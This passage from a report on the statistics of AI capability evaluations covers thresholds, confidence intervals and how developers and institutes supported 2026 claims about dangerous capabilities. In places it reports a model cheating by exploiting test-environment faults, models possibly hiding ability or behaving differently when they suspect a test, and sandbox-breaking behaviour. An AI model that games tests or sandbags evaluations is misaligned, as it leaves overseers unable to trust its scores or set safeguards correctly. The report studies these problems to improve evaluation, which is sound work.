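Part of that gap comes from how METR measures human time. Its contractors are new to each problem, whereas a company's own researchers know their code and work faster. Naam cites estimates that this could account for up to a factor of ten, which would leave a factor of three or four to explain. Messier work plausibly explains much of the rest, but no one has timed either company's tasks with METR's procedure, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain.

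METR acknowledges on its page that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work and that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. The METR author adds that companies can train models on anything a program can grade, which makes it hard to build gradable tasks that don't overestimate performance elsewhere. A follow-up METR study found that horizons also vary by field. They were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight.

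In November 2026 METR published an update with new tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some of the new tasks take people far longer than the old ones and others are more open-ended. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A 50% horizon that includes tasks like these covers a different population of tasks from a Time Horizon 1.1 figure, so old and new models have to be run on the same suite to be compared.

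## When does a result place a model above or below a capability threshold?

A capability threshold links an estimate of a model's capability to a decision about safeguards. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to define the threshold when they design the test, so that it is settled before the results arrive. In the paper's example, a model crosses the threshold if it can write code that spreads through a network and causes damage 10% of the time.

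A threshold that sets a success rate needs different evidence from one that only requires a model to be able to do something. If the threshold were "can write such code at all", one success would put a model above it. With the 10% rate, a model that succeeded on one of 50 independent tasks would be below the threshold, because the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 9%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes a similar case in red-team testing, where testers try to make a model produce harmful output. Suppose a model gives one harmful reply to 520 prompts, and the question is whether its harm rate is 1% or 0.5%. A rate of 1% would produce about five harmful replies on average, so a single one favours the lower rate by about seven to one.

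### What a success proves and what a failure leaves open

When a threshold depends only on whether a model can do a task, one valid success is enough to place the model above it. To be valid, the success must have been graded correctly, and the model must have done the work itself, without a tester's hints or a memorised solution. If the procedure has a probability ε of reporting a success the model didn't achieve, a reported success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by up to 1/ε, or up to a hundredfold for a 1% error rate. Kaur asks for a reproduced success, which helps to exclude accidents but not a consistent fault in the grader.

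Failed tests support the conclusion that a model lacks dangerous capabilities only if further assumptions hold. *Declare and Justify* (2024) lists several. The tests must cover the capabilities that could cause harm. A model that fails a proxy task, a simpler stand-in for the dangerous one, must also be unable to do the dangerous task. Elicitation, the evaluators' work to prompt, equip and tune the model, must have brought out everything it can do.

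*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper limits on capability, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation was good enough. It cites CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of finding and exploiting software flaws, on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one common type of flaw. The paper treats that score as a sign of weak elicitation, not of the model's limit.

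An evaluator can measure how well an elicitation method works, so that position is a little too strong. Kaur recommends a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds 90% of the time against capable models and reports a false success 10% of the time against models that lack the capability. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that a new model is capable by a factor of nine. If the false-success rate were 85%, a failed campaign would cut the odds by only a third. The success rate against capable models is 90% in both cases, so that rate alone doesn't show how strong the evidence from a failed campaign is.

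If an expert sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, that counts as one trial. A control also doesn't help much if the new model behaves differently from the reference model, for instance by hiding its ability when it detects a test. This problem matters less for misuse, where the relevant capabilities are those that people can draw out of the model, than for concerns about what a model might do on its own initiative.

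### Opposite decisions from the same results

Suppose a model runs each of 20 tasks ten times and passes 42% of the runs. The threshold is a 50% success rate. The between-task variance B is 0.16, and the within-task variance W is 0.0836.

If the threshold applies to these 20 tasks, only the variation between runs matters. The standard error is the square root of 0.0836/200, or 2.0 points. The 95% interval runs from 38% to 46%, so the model is below the threshold.

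If the threshold applies to all tasks of this kind, the standard error is the square root of (0.16 + 0.00836)/20, or 9.2 points. The interval now runs from 24% to 60%, so the model could be on either side of the threshold. With only 20 tasks, the evaluator should also replace 1.96 with 2.09, a standard correction for small samples, which gives a wider interval, from 23% to 61%. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% on new tasks would score 42% or lower on about one set of 20 tasks in five.

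An analyst who pooled the 200 runs would get an interval from 35% to 49%. That interval ends just below the threshold, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that the model fell short on new tasks as well.

Both correct intervals assume that the prompt and scaffold stay the same. Changing only the scaffold can move a score by more than eight points, as it did for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified. An increase of that size would lift this model above the threshold, even on the same 20 tasks.

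### When a model never succeeds

The usual interval collapses when a score is 0%, so evaluators need another method for capabilities that a model never shows. If a model's true success rate on new tasks is p, it will fail all of n independent tasks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With zero successes, the bound is 26% for 10 tasks, 14% for 20, 3% for 100 and 1% for 300. When the number of tasks, n, is large, the bound is approximately 3/n (the rule of three). To show that a model is below the 10% threshold in the network example, an evaluator would need 29 independent tasks with no successes, or 46 with at most one success.

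An upper bound on a model's success rate applies only to what the evaluator sampled. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) applies the rule of three to a model that fails one problem in all 128 attempts, which gives a bound of about 2.3% for that problem alone.

Suppose a model attempts 10 tasks 10 times each and fails all 100 runs. The 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate on new tasks would be 3% if the runs were as informative as 100 different tasks, and 26% if they were only as informative as 10. The correct bound depends on how closely runs of the same task agree. If the model either always passes or always fails each task, the 90 repeat runs add no information and the bound is 26%.

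Real models are often close to that extreme. In the LeetCode experiment, Zhou and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.74 between runs of the same problem. With ten runs per task, that correlation gives a design effect of 7.7, so 100 runs would count as about 13 tasks and the bound would be 21%. Kaur warns that using an adjusted sample size in this formula is only a rough method, and prefers a beta-binomial model, which uses a flexible curve to describe how pass rates vary across tasks. With the same correlation, that model gives a bound of about 16%.

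The evaluator has to take the correlation from a similar evaluation in which some runs passed, because a table of 100 fails has no variation from which to estimate it. Without such an evaluation, the safe choice is to count 10 tasks and report 26%, though even that is too low if several of the tasks share a source.

A low upper bound on the harm rate can also be too high to reassure when the harm is rare and severe. Zero harmful replies to 520 independent prompts give an upper bound of 0.57%. But a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 harmful replies a day at a million requests a day, and it would pass the same test 59% of the time. Kaur calculates that reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts. None of the eight test sets in the paper has more than 2,100.

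### Estimate, upper bound or lower bound

Inspectors in other fields have long had to judge measurements that fall near a limit. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from OIML, the intergovernmental body for legal measurement, sets out three decision rules for such cases.

Under simple acceptance, the inspector compares the measured value with the limit and ignores the uncertainty. When the value is very close to the limit, a decision to accept or reject has about a 50% chance of being wrong.

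Under guarded acceptance, an item passes only if its measured value is inside the limit by a safety margin. A common margin is two standard errors, which limits the chance of wrongly accepting an item to about 2.3%. By this rule, an AI model counts as below a threshold only when the upper bound on its success rate is below that threshold.

Guarded rejection puts the margin on the other side of the limit, to protect people from false accusations. OIML gives the example of a police radar with a standard error of 2%. If the speed limit is 100 km/h and the police want to be 99.9% sure before they issue a ticket, they should act only on readings of 107 km/h or more. An AI regulator following this rule would treat a model as above a threshold only when the lower bound on its score was above that threshold.

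The 42% result gives these one-sided 95% bounds:

| Number to compare with 50% | Same 20 tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 42%, below | 42%, below |
| Upper bound | 45%, below | 58%, not shown to be below |
| Lower bound | 39%, not shown to be above | 26%, not shown to be above |

For the same 20 tasks, all three rules allow the model to go without added safeguards. For new tasks, only the upper-bound rule requires them. Whoever chooses the rule should base the choice on how serious each kind of mistake would be.

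Let L be the harm from missing a dangerous model divided by the harm from a false alarm, such as an unnecessary delay. The developer minimizes expected harm by adding safeguards whenever the probability that the model is above the threshold exceeds 1/(1 + L). Kaur states the same rule in terms of odds.

In the example, an evaluator with no earlier opinion of the model would estimate about a 20% chance that it exceeds 50% on new tasks. Safeguards are then worthwhile if a missed danger is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm. If it is 100 times as bad, safeguards are worthwhile unless that chance is below 1%, which would require the model to score roughly 28% or less on the 20 tasks.

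An evaluator who had an opinion before the test should use that opinion. If the model's predecessor scored 48% and the new model does better on other tests, the probability that the new model is above the threshold is higher than 20%.

The cost ratio also determines how large a test must be. Taking a ratio of 100 and even starting odds, Kaur calculates how many prompts must produce no harmful reply before an evaluator can accept that a model's harm rate is half the level of concern. The test needs 915 prompts when that level is 1% and about 92,000 when it is 0.01%, which few evaluators could afford.

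Setting L as high as possible for the sake of safety would be a mistake. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. People may also stop acting on alarms that are nearly always false.

### How many tasks a decision needs

Running the 20 tasks more often would not settle the question about new tasks. Even endless runs would only reduce the margin from ±18.0 to ±17.5 points. To reach a margin of d, the number of tasks must be

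N = 1.96² × (B + W/R)/d²

With the variances from the example, this gives:

| 95% margin for new tasks | Tasks, one run each | Tasks, ten runs each |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 94 | 65 |
| ±8 points | 147 | 102 |
| ±5 points | 375 | 259 |
| ±3 points | 1,040 | 719 |

The model is 8 points below the threshold, so ±8 might seem to be enough. But if its true rate is 42%, about half of all test sets will give a score above that, and the interval will then include 50%. Miller gives a formula for comparing two models that also works for comparing one model with a fixed threshold. For an 80% chance that the interval excludes a threshold at distance δ, the number of tasks is

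N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (B + W/R)/δ²

Here δ is 0.08, and the formula gives 299 tasks with one run each or 207 tasks with ten runs each. Halving the distance to the threshold would quadruple these numbers, so a model very close to a threshold may be impossible to classify with a practical number of tasks. The evaluator still has to act, and can use the cost rule to decide when the interval is inconclusive.

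### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Some thresholds concern uplift, which is how much an AI model improves what people can do. For these thresholds, the sampling unit is a person. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of the participants, 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and 76 could use only the internet.

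The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference is not significant, but the interval ranges from a large reduction in the success rate with AI to a rate 2.62 times as high.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a hierarchical Bayesian model. They estimated that, for new people and a new task of the same kind, AI multiplies the success rate by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If a regulator had set the threshold at a doubling of novices' success, the trial couldn't place the models above or below it, because the interval includes both no effect and a doubling. If the threshold were a tripling, the models would be below it.

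The trial was less informative than planned because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had designed it for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, warn that evaluations of general-purpose AI without enough statistical power can miss real capabilities and exaggerate those that do appear significant.

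Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, although this difference was not quite significant. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked, but extra attempts by the same 153 people would not have enlarged the sample of people. An estimate for a new laboratory task is based on only five tasks, so its interval must depend partly on the Bayesian model's assumptions, as in the two-domain example from the UK AI Security Institute.

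Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. More practised users might have gained more, and developers have released much stronger models since the trial.

### Can a test score stand for harm in the world?

One objection to these calculations is that thresholds exist to prevent harm, which test scores don't measure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that evaluators can't observe whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help. They can test whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice exam about making a pathogen. An interval around the exam score doesn't show what fraction of people who pass could build the weapon.

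Test results can overstate or understate the harm a model could do. Before the trial by Hong and colleagues, leading models had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, but in the trial they gave novices at most modest help in the laboratory. A threshold based on those benchmarks might have raised a false alarm. Paskov and colleagues give an example of the opposite mistake. Meta tested whether Llama 3 would comply with harmful requests, but did not account for users cheaply removing its safeguards with some extra training. The tests could therefore make the model look safer than it would be in practice.

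A test that doesn't measure harm is often defended as a useful early warning. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework, which uses two stages. If preliminary tests can't rule out a hazardous capability, the developer runs in-depth evaluations with better prompts, extra training and tools. A false alarm at the first stage then leads to more testing, which is a much smaller burden than withholding a safe model.

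A cautious trigger needs to be well below the level that causes concern. Suppose experts judge that a model becomes dangerous when it can do half of all tasks of a certain kind. If the trigger for further tests is a score of 50% on 20 tasks, a model exactly at the danger level will miss the trigger about half the time. If the trigger is 30%, and the variances are in the same proportions as before, that model will miss it only about 2% of the time. A much weaker model, with a true rate of 20%, would be tested further unnecessarily about 9% of the time.

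The margin also has to allow for improvements after the test. *Safety Cases* (2024) points out that better scaffolds could make a released model more dangerous, so developers who argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe must show a large margin of safety. For a similar reason, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating evaluation results as lower bounds on what a model can do.

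The early-warning reply is convincing only if dangerous models do well on the test. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) makes this an explicit step in an argument that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. The developer has to justify the choice of proxy tasks and the pass mark, so that a score below the mark implies that the model poses no concern in the scenario. Proxy tasks easier than the real attack are better for this purpose, since a model that fails them is unlikely to manage the attack, but models will also pass them long before they are dangerous.

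Once every new model exceeds a threshold, that threshold no longer helps to tell them apart. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem, in which results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons all exceeded two of the thresholds, and only stricter criteria identified radiological weapons as needing more safeguards and retesting. Evaluators can respond with harder proxy tasks or with trials like the one by Hong and colleagues, but these cost far more per task or per person, so the samples are likely to be small and the intervals wide.

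## How do developers and institutes support their threshold claims?

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and AISI all published conclusions about how close particular models had come to worrying levels of ability. When they summarised their reasons, they often compared a new model with an earlier one and relied on experts to judge the difference. They seldom pointed to a single score and pass mark.

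| Conclusion | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September: Claude Opus 5.5 is below the level for novel chemical and biological weapons | Comparison with an earlier model, and expert judgement of its weaknesses |
| Anthropic, November: Claude Mythos 5.2 is below the same level | A study with teams of experts |
| Anthropic, September: AI has not caused a sustained doubling of its research speed | Internal measures of progress, with outside testing |
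| OpenAI, September: GPT-6 Astra is at the Critical level in cybersecurity | Additional evaluations after a first round of tests and expert assessment |
| METR, June: GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research | Benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend |
| AISI, July: open-weight models are four to seven months behind in cyber ability | Scores on cyber tasks and simulated networks |

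### Anthropic on chemical and biological weapons

For each model, Anthropic publishes a system card that describes its tests and safety conclusions. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its rules for matching safeguards to capabilities, has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, places the model at CB-1 but not at CB-2. In the executive summary, Anthropic supports this placement by comparing Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly, and Opus 5.5 was no better on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic concludes that these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human experts.

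Explaining why a model fails can support a claim about new tasks better than counting its failures. A model that fails ten tasks because it can't judge whether an idea is sound will probably fail an eleventh that needs the same judgement. But the argument holds only if building a weapon requires that skill and the human user won't supply it.

A comparison with an earlier model also depends on how that model was classified. In June, Anthropic called its CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". A company that compares each model only with the last one can also miss a gradual rise. If every release scores four points above its predecessor, and the tests can't reliably detect a gap of less than five, the company can truthfully report a modest difference in each model card. After five releases the total gain is 20 points, which would show up if every model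 were compared with the same fixed reference.

Anthropic released a newer model on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Both names refer to the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. In the system card, Anthropic again concludes that the model has not reached CB-2, and this time gives details of a study in which experts used the model on two research problems, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare-earth elements.

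Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review in his newsletter on AI, quotes the main results:

- No report to date, with this model or earlier ones, had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
- Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage problem said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare-earth problem.

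The low feasibility scores are the best evidence for Anthropic's conclusion. The other two results show that the model helped, but they rely on estimates of what would have happened without it. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, a second group worked without AI, so the researchers could measure the difference.

The samples are also small. If the participants were independent, 13 out of 16 would give a 95% Wilson interval from 57% to 93% for similar experts. They worked in teams, so the correct interval is probably wider. A claim about other research problems would be based on a sample of only two problems.

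Teams also reported significant trouble with the software and tools around the model. Those problems may have lowered the feasibility scores, in which case the study partly measured poor elicitation. But the graders also found errors that better tools might not fix. Anthropic describes the model as strong at literature review and computational analysis but poor at judging what is novel and which technical details matter.

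Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below CB-2, because a modest improvement is unlikely to have raised it to that threshold. But he wants to know what higher number would have counted as crossing it, and he doubts that this method will detect a dangerous model in advance.

### A sustained doubling of research speed

Anthropic's threshold for AI research has two parts. The first is whether a model can substitute for the company's research scientists and engineers. The second is whether AI has dramatically accelerated development, which the Opus 5.5 card expresses as a sustained doubling of pace attributable to AI.

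For the first part, Anthropic again compares models. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 was below the threshold on the grounds that it was less capable than Mythos 5 "on every automated evaluation". If Mythos 5 was below the threshold and the tests rank the models correctly, Sonnet 5 must be below it too, so Anthropic doesn't need to set a pass mark for the tests.

Comparing a new model with a reference model below the threshold provides weaker evidence when the new model equals or exceeds the reference model. Anthropic described Opus 5's research abilities in July as comparable to those of Mythos 5. It rated Opus 5.5 at or slightly above Mythos 5.1. A model slightly better than one below the threshold could be on either side of it. Anthropic also needs to know how far the reference model was from the threshold, which a ranking doesn't show. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 remained far from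 substituting for the company's researchers.

For the second part, the Opus 5.5 card reports that internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". Six weeks later, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated the pace of progress from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the estimate that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

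Anthropic's cards gave lower figures than METR. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the estimate at no less than 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 card and about 1.7 in the later Haiku 5.5 card. METR's figure is higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports how much METR's figure changed with other choices of data and analysis.

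| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 card | at least 1.5 times |
| Haiku 5.5 card | about 1.7 times |
| METR, including unreleased Anthropic models | 1.9 times |
| METR, including other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| METR, across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

Each data point in this trend is a model. Rerunning the benchmarks would make each point slightly more precise, but the estimate depends far more on which models it includes. METR also warns that the index may exaggerate the improvement in real work because it covers tasks with easily checked answers, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

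The threshold counts only acceleration caused by AI. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. Applying the same share to the ends of the interval gives a range from 1.4 to 2.4, which includes 2 even without accounting for uncertainty about the 80%.

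These figures don't settle whether the model crosses the threshold, because the best estimate is below a doubling but the upper bound is above it. Anthropic says its measures do not show a doubling. That wording fits a rule that counts the threshold as crossed only when the evidence demonstrates it. If the rule instead required Anthropic to rule out a doubling, the same evidence would call for more safeguards.

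Some reviewers think Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that it appeared to have done so, from her reading of the assessment and the RSP. Mowshowitz objects to the card for Mythos 5.2, which came out a few days after METR's assessment and still treated the threshold as not reached. The 1.9 figure alone doesn't establish either view, because it is an average over a year. But METR found that AI's contribution had grown during the year, so the effect in October was probably larger than the average.

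In informal polls, Anthropic staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and making individuals faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report on where Anthropic stands relative to the RSP.

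### OpenAI's move from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to the RSP, has a High level and a more serious Critical level. The company had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity. In early August 2026, OpenAI wrote of Astra, then unreleased, that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) reports that this judgement followed internal testing and expert assessment.

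By 18 August, OpenAI had "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI said it now believed Astra did meet the threshold. It attributed the change to more evidence and additional evaluations.

The August wording, "cannot rule out," means that the evidence was too weak to place Astra below the threshold, which would also be true of a model that OpenAI had barely tested. The September wording, "meets," requires positive evidence that Astra has the ability. OpenAI tightened its precautions after the August statement without waiting for the September one, which is the cautious way to use an upper bound. Its rule for Astra therefore placed the burden of proof on showing that the model was below the threshold, the opposite of Anthropic's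 wording about research speed.

The definition of Critical sets no success rate. A model meets it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a high-level goal. One valid success would show that a model can do this to one system. Meeting the "many" requirement takes successes on several systems, and the claim extends to systems OpenAI did not test only if the tested ones are representative.

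OpenAI's plain-language version from September is slightly looser, describing a model that can do this "with the right tools and access" and without a person guiding each step. A model that needed occasional human help would fit that description but not the formal phrase "without human intervention". This matters because a little help can decide whether a long task succeeds. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, uses almost the same wording.

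Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model found 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws in an Anthropic benchmark. With so many tasks, the usual margin of error for new tasks of the same kind is only ±1.4 points, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the model's training data described some of the flaws. A search for unknown flaws avoids this contamination.

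The same article quotes a Mozilla engineer who says Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in searches for new flaws in Firefox. This is better evidence about untested software, since earlier searches had already removed the easier flaws. But it covers only one product and comes from a partner that has worked closely with Anthropic.

Calling a model Critical also has drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may flag legitimate activity as misuse and slow or stop a user's task, even one unrelated to security.

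### METR's judgement on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks before the model's release. The model often cheated, for example by exploiting faults in the test environment instead of solving the task. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

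| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest. Extra runs would not resolve the difference, because the disagreement is about what counts as a pass. Excluding the attempts also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

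METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on further benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in capabilities, which together led it to believe that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research.

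The argument is reasonable if the best existing models were far from automating research, because METR then needed only good evidence against a sudden jump, not a precise horizon. The trend alone can't provide that evidence, since it wouldn't predict a model that departs from it. METR therefore had to rely on the benchmark scores to rule out a jump, and those scores came from the company whose model it was judging.

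OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes a stronger claim about the same model, placing GPT-5.6 Sol below even the High level for self-improvement. METR had enough evidence to reject the more extreme level, but that claim is easier to support.

### AISI's comparison of open-weight models

AISI made a narrower claim in July about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on AISI's cyber evaluations as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

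The tests included specific cyber tasks and simulated networks, The Decoder reports. In the spring, AISI's set of short cyber exercises had 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. That many tasks can show fairly well how a model ranks against its predecessors. It is less certain that the gap has narrowed, because the two ranges overlap and the recent one comes from only two models.

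AISI compared cyber scores, so its result doesn't show whether the open models are above or below a danger level, or how far behind they are in biology or AI research. A model's abilities can differ a great deal between fields. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* describes a model that rivals Anthropic's strongest on many practical tasks but is weaker at cyber offence and dangerous biology, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. A developer that trained heavily on cyber tasks would produce a model that is stronger in cyber than in other fields.

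Even within cybersecurity, a test may cover only a narrow area. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested Kimi K3, another open-weight model, on ExploitBench. The Decoder reports that this benchmark uses 41 flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, and that the leading US models averaged 76.2%. For one model with that score, the margin for new flaws in V8 could be as large as ±13 points. No margin calculated from these tasks applies to other software, since they all come from one component. Kimi K3 scored so far below the leading models that chance is unlikely to explain the gap on V8.

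### The case for judging on all the evidence

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the company's April system card, explains that the new version puts less weight on tests that rule a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. The April model, Claude Mythos Preview, had reached the top of many concrete tests, so Anthropic had to use judgement to conclude that catastrophic risk was still low.

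There is a good argument for this approach. When every new model passes a test, a developer that keeps the old pass mark has to treat them all as dangerous, and one that drops the test has nothing to replace it. Studies with experts, the reasons for failures and reports from outside testers are still informative, even though nobody can combine them into one score.

An overall judgement can also take account of things that no test was designed to find. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", a change that capability scores alone would not have justified. It cited greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

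Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Suppose a model fails three tests, and each failure is three times as likely for a model below the threshold as for one above it. Starting from even odds, three independent failures make the model 27 times as likely to be below the threshold as above it, a probability of 96%. If the model failed all three tests for one shared reason, such as poor tools, the failures count as little more than one, and the probability is closer to 75%.

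If a model performs differently when it suspects it is being tested, that suspicion can affect every test in the portfolio at once. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Critics object that overall judgement has no fixed standard, so no result is certain to change the conclusion. Mowshowitz describes the process as gathering a lot of data and then deciding by feel, although he thinks it usually leads to good decisions. In his February piece *Claude Opus 4.6*, he supported the safeguards Anthropic chose for that model but warned that the company's process was "breaking down" and might not reach the right answer for later models.

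Developers can also change their thresholds. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic reworded its definitions in August. The new CB-2 definition covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. He finds this a reasonable main concern but worries that it leaves out other ways a model could help. The September conclusion about Opus 5.5 uses this narrower test, so it may not be comparable with judgements made under the old wording.

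METR examined this kind of reasoning in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers Anthropic's report of February 2026. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research. METR had access to some unpublished material and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, though the risk could still have been very low. METR (2026) also prepared an updated review to cover changes that it expected Anthropic to make.

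Outside reviewers depend on developers for access to closed models. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access to their models and free use of them. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says that this review changed none of its conclusions, but cautions readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR lists 15 model evaluations, 12 of which it carried out in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights METR could obtain without permission.

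## What should an evaluation report state?

Readers can't tell which claim a score supports unless the evaluator describes how they produced it. Readers need to know how many tasks, groups of tasks and runs the evaluation included, how the evaluator combined the runs, and which sampling unit the interval refers to. They also need to know what wider set of tasks the benchmark represents, whether the evaluator tuned the prompt on the benchmark's own tasks, and how large a budget the model had for each attempt.

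### Four sets of guidance

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is the only one of the four tied to a law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter (European Commission, 2025) applies only to providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of very large-scale harm.

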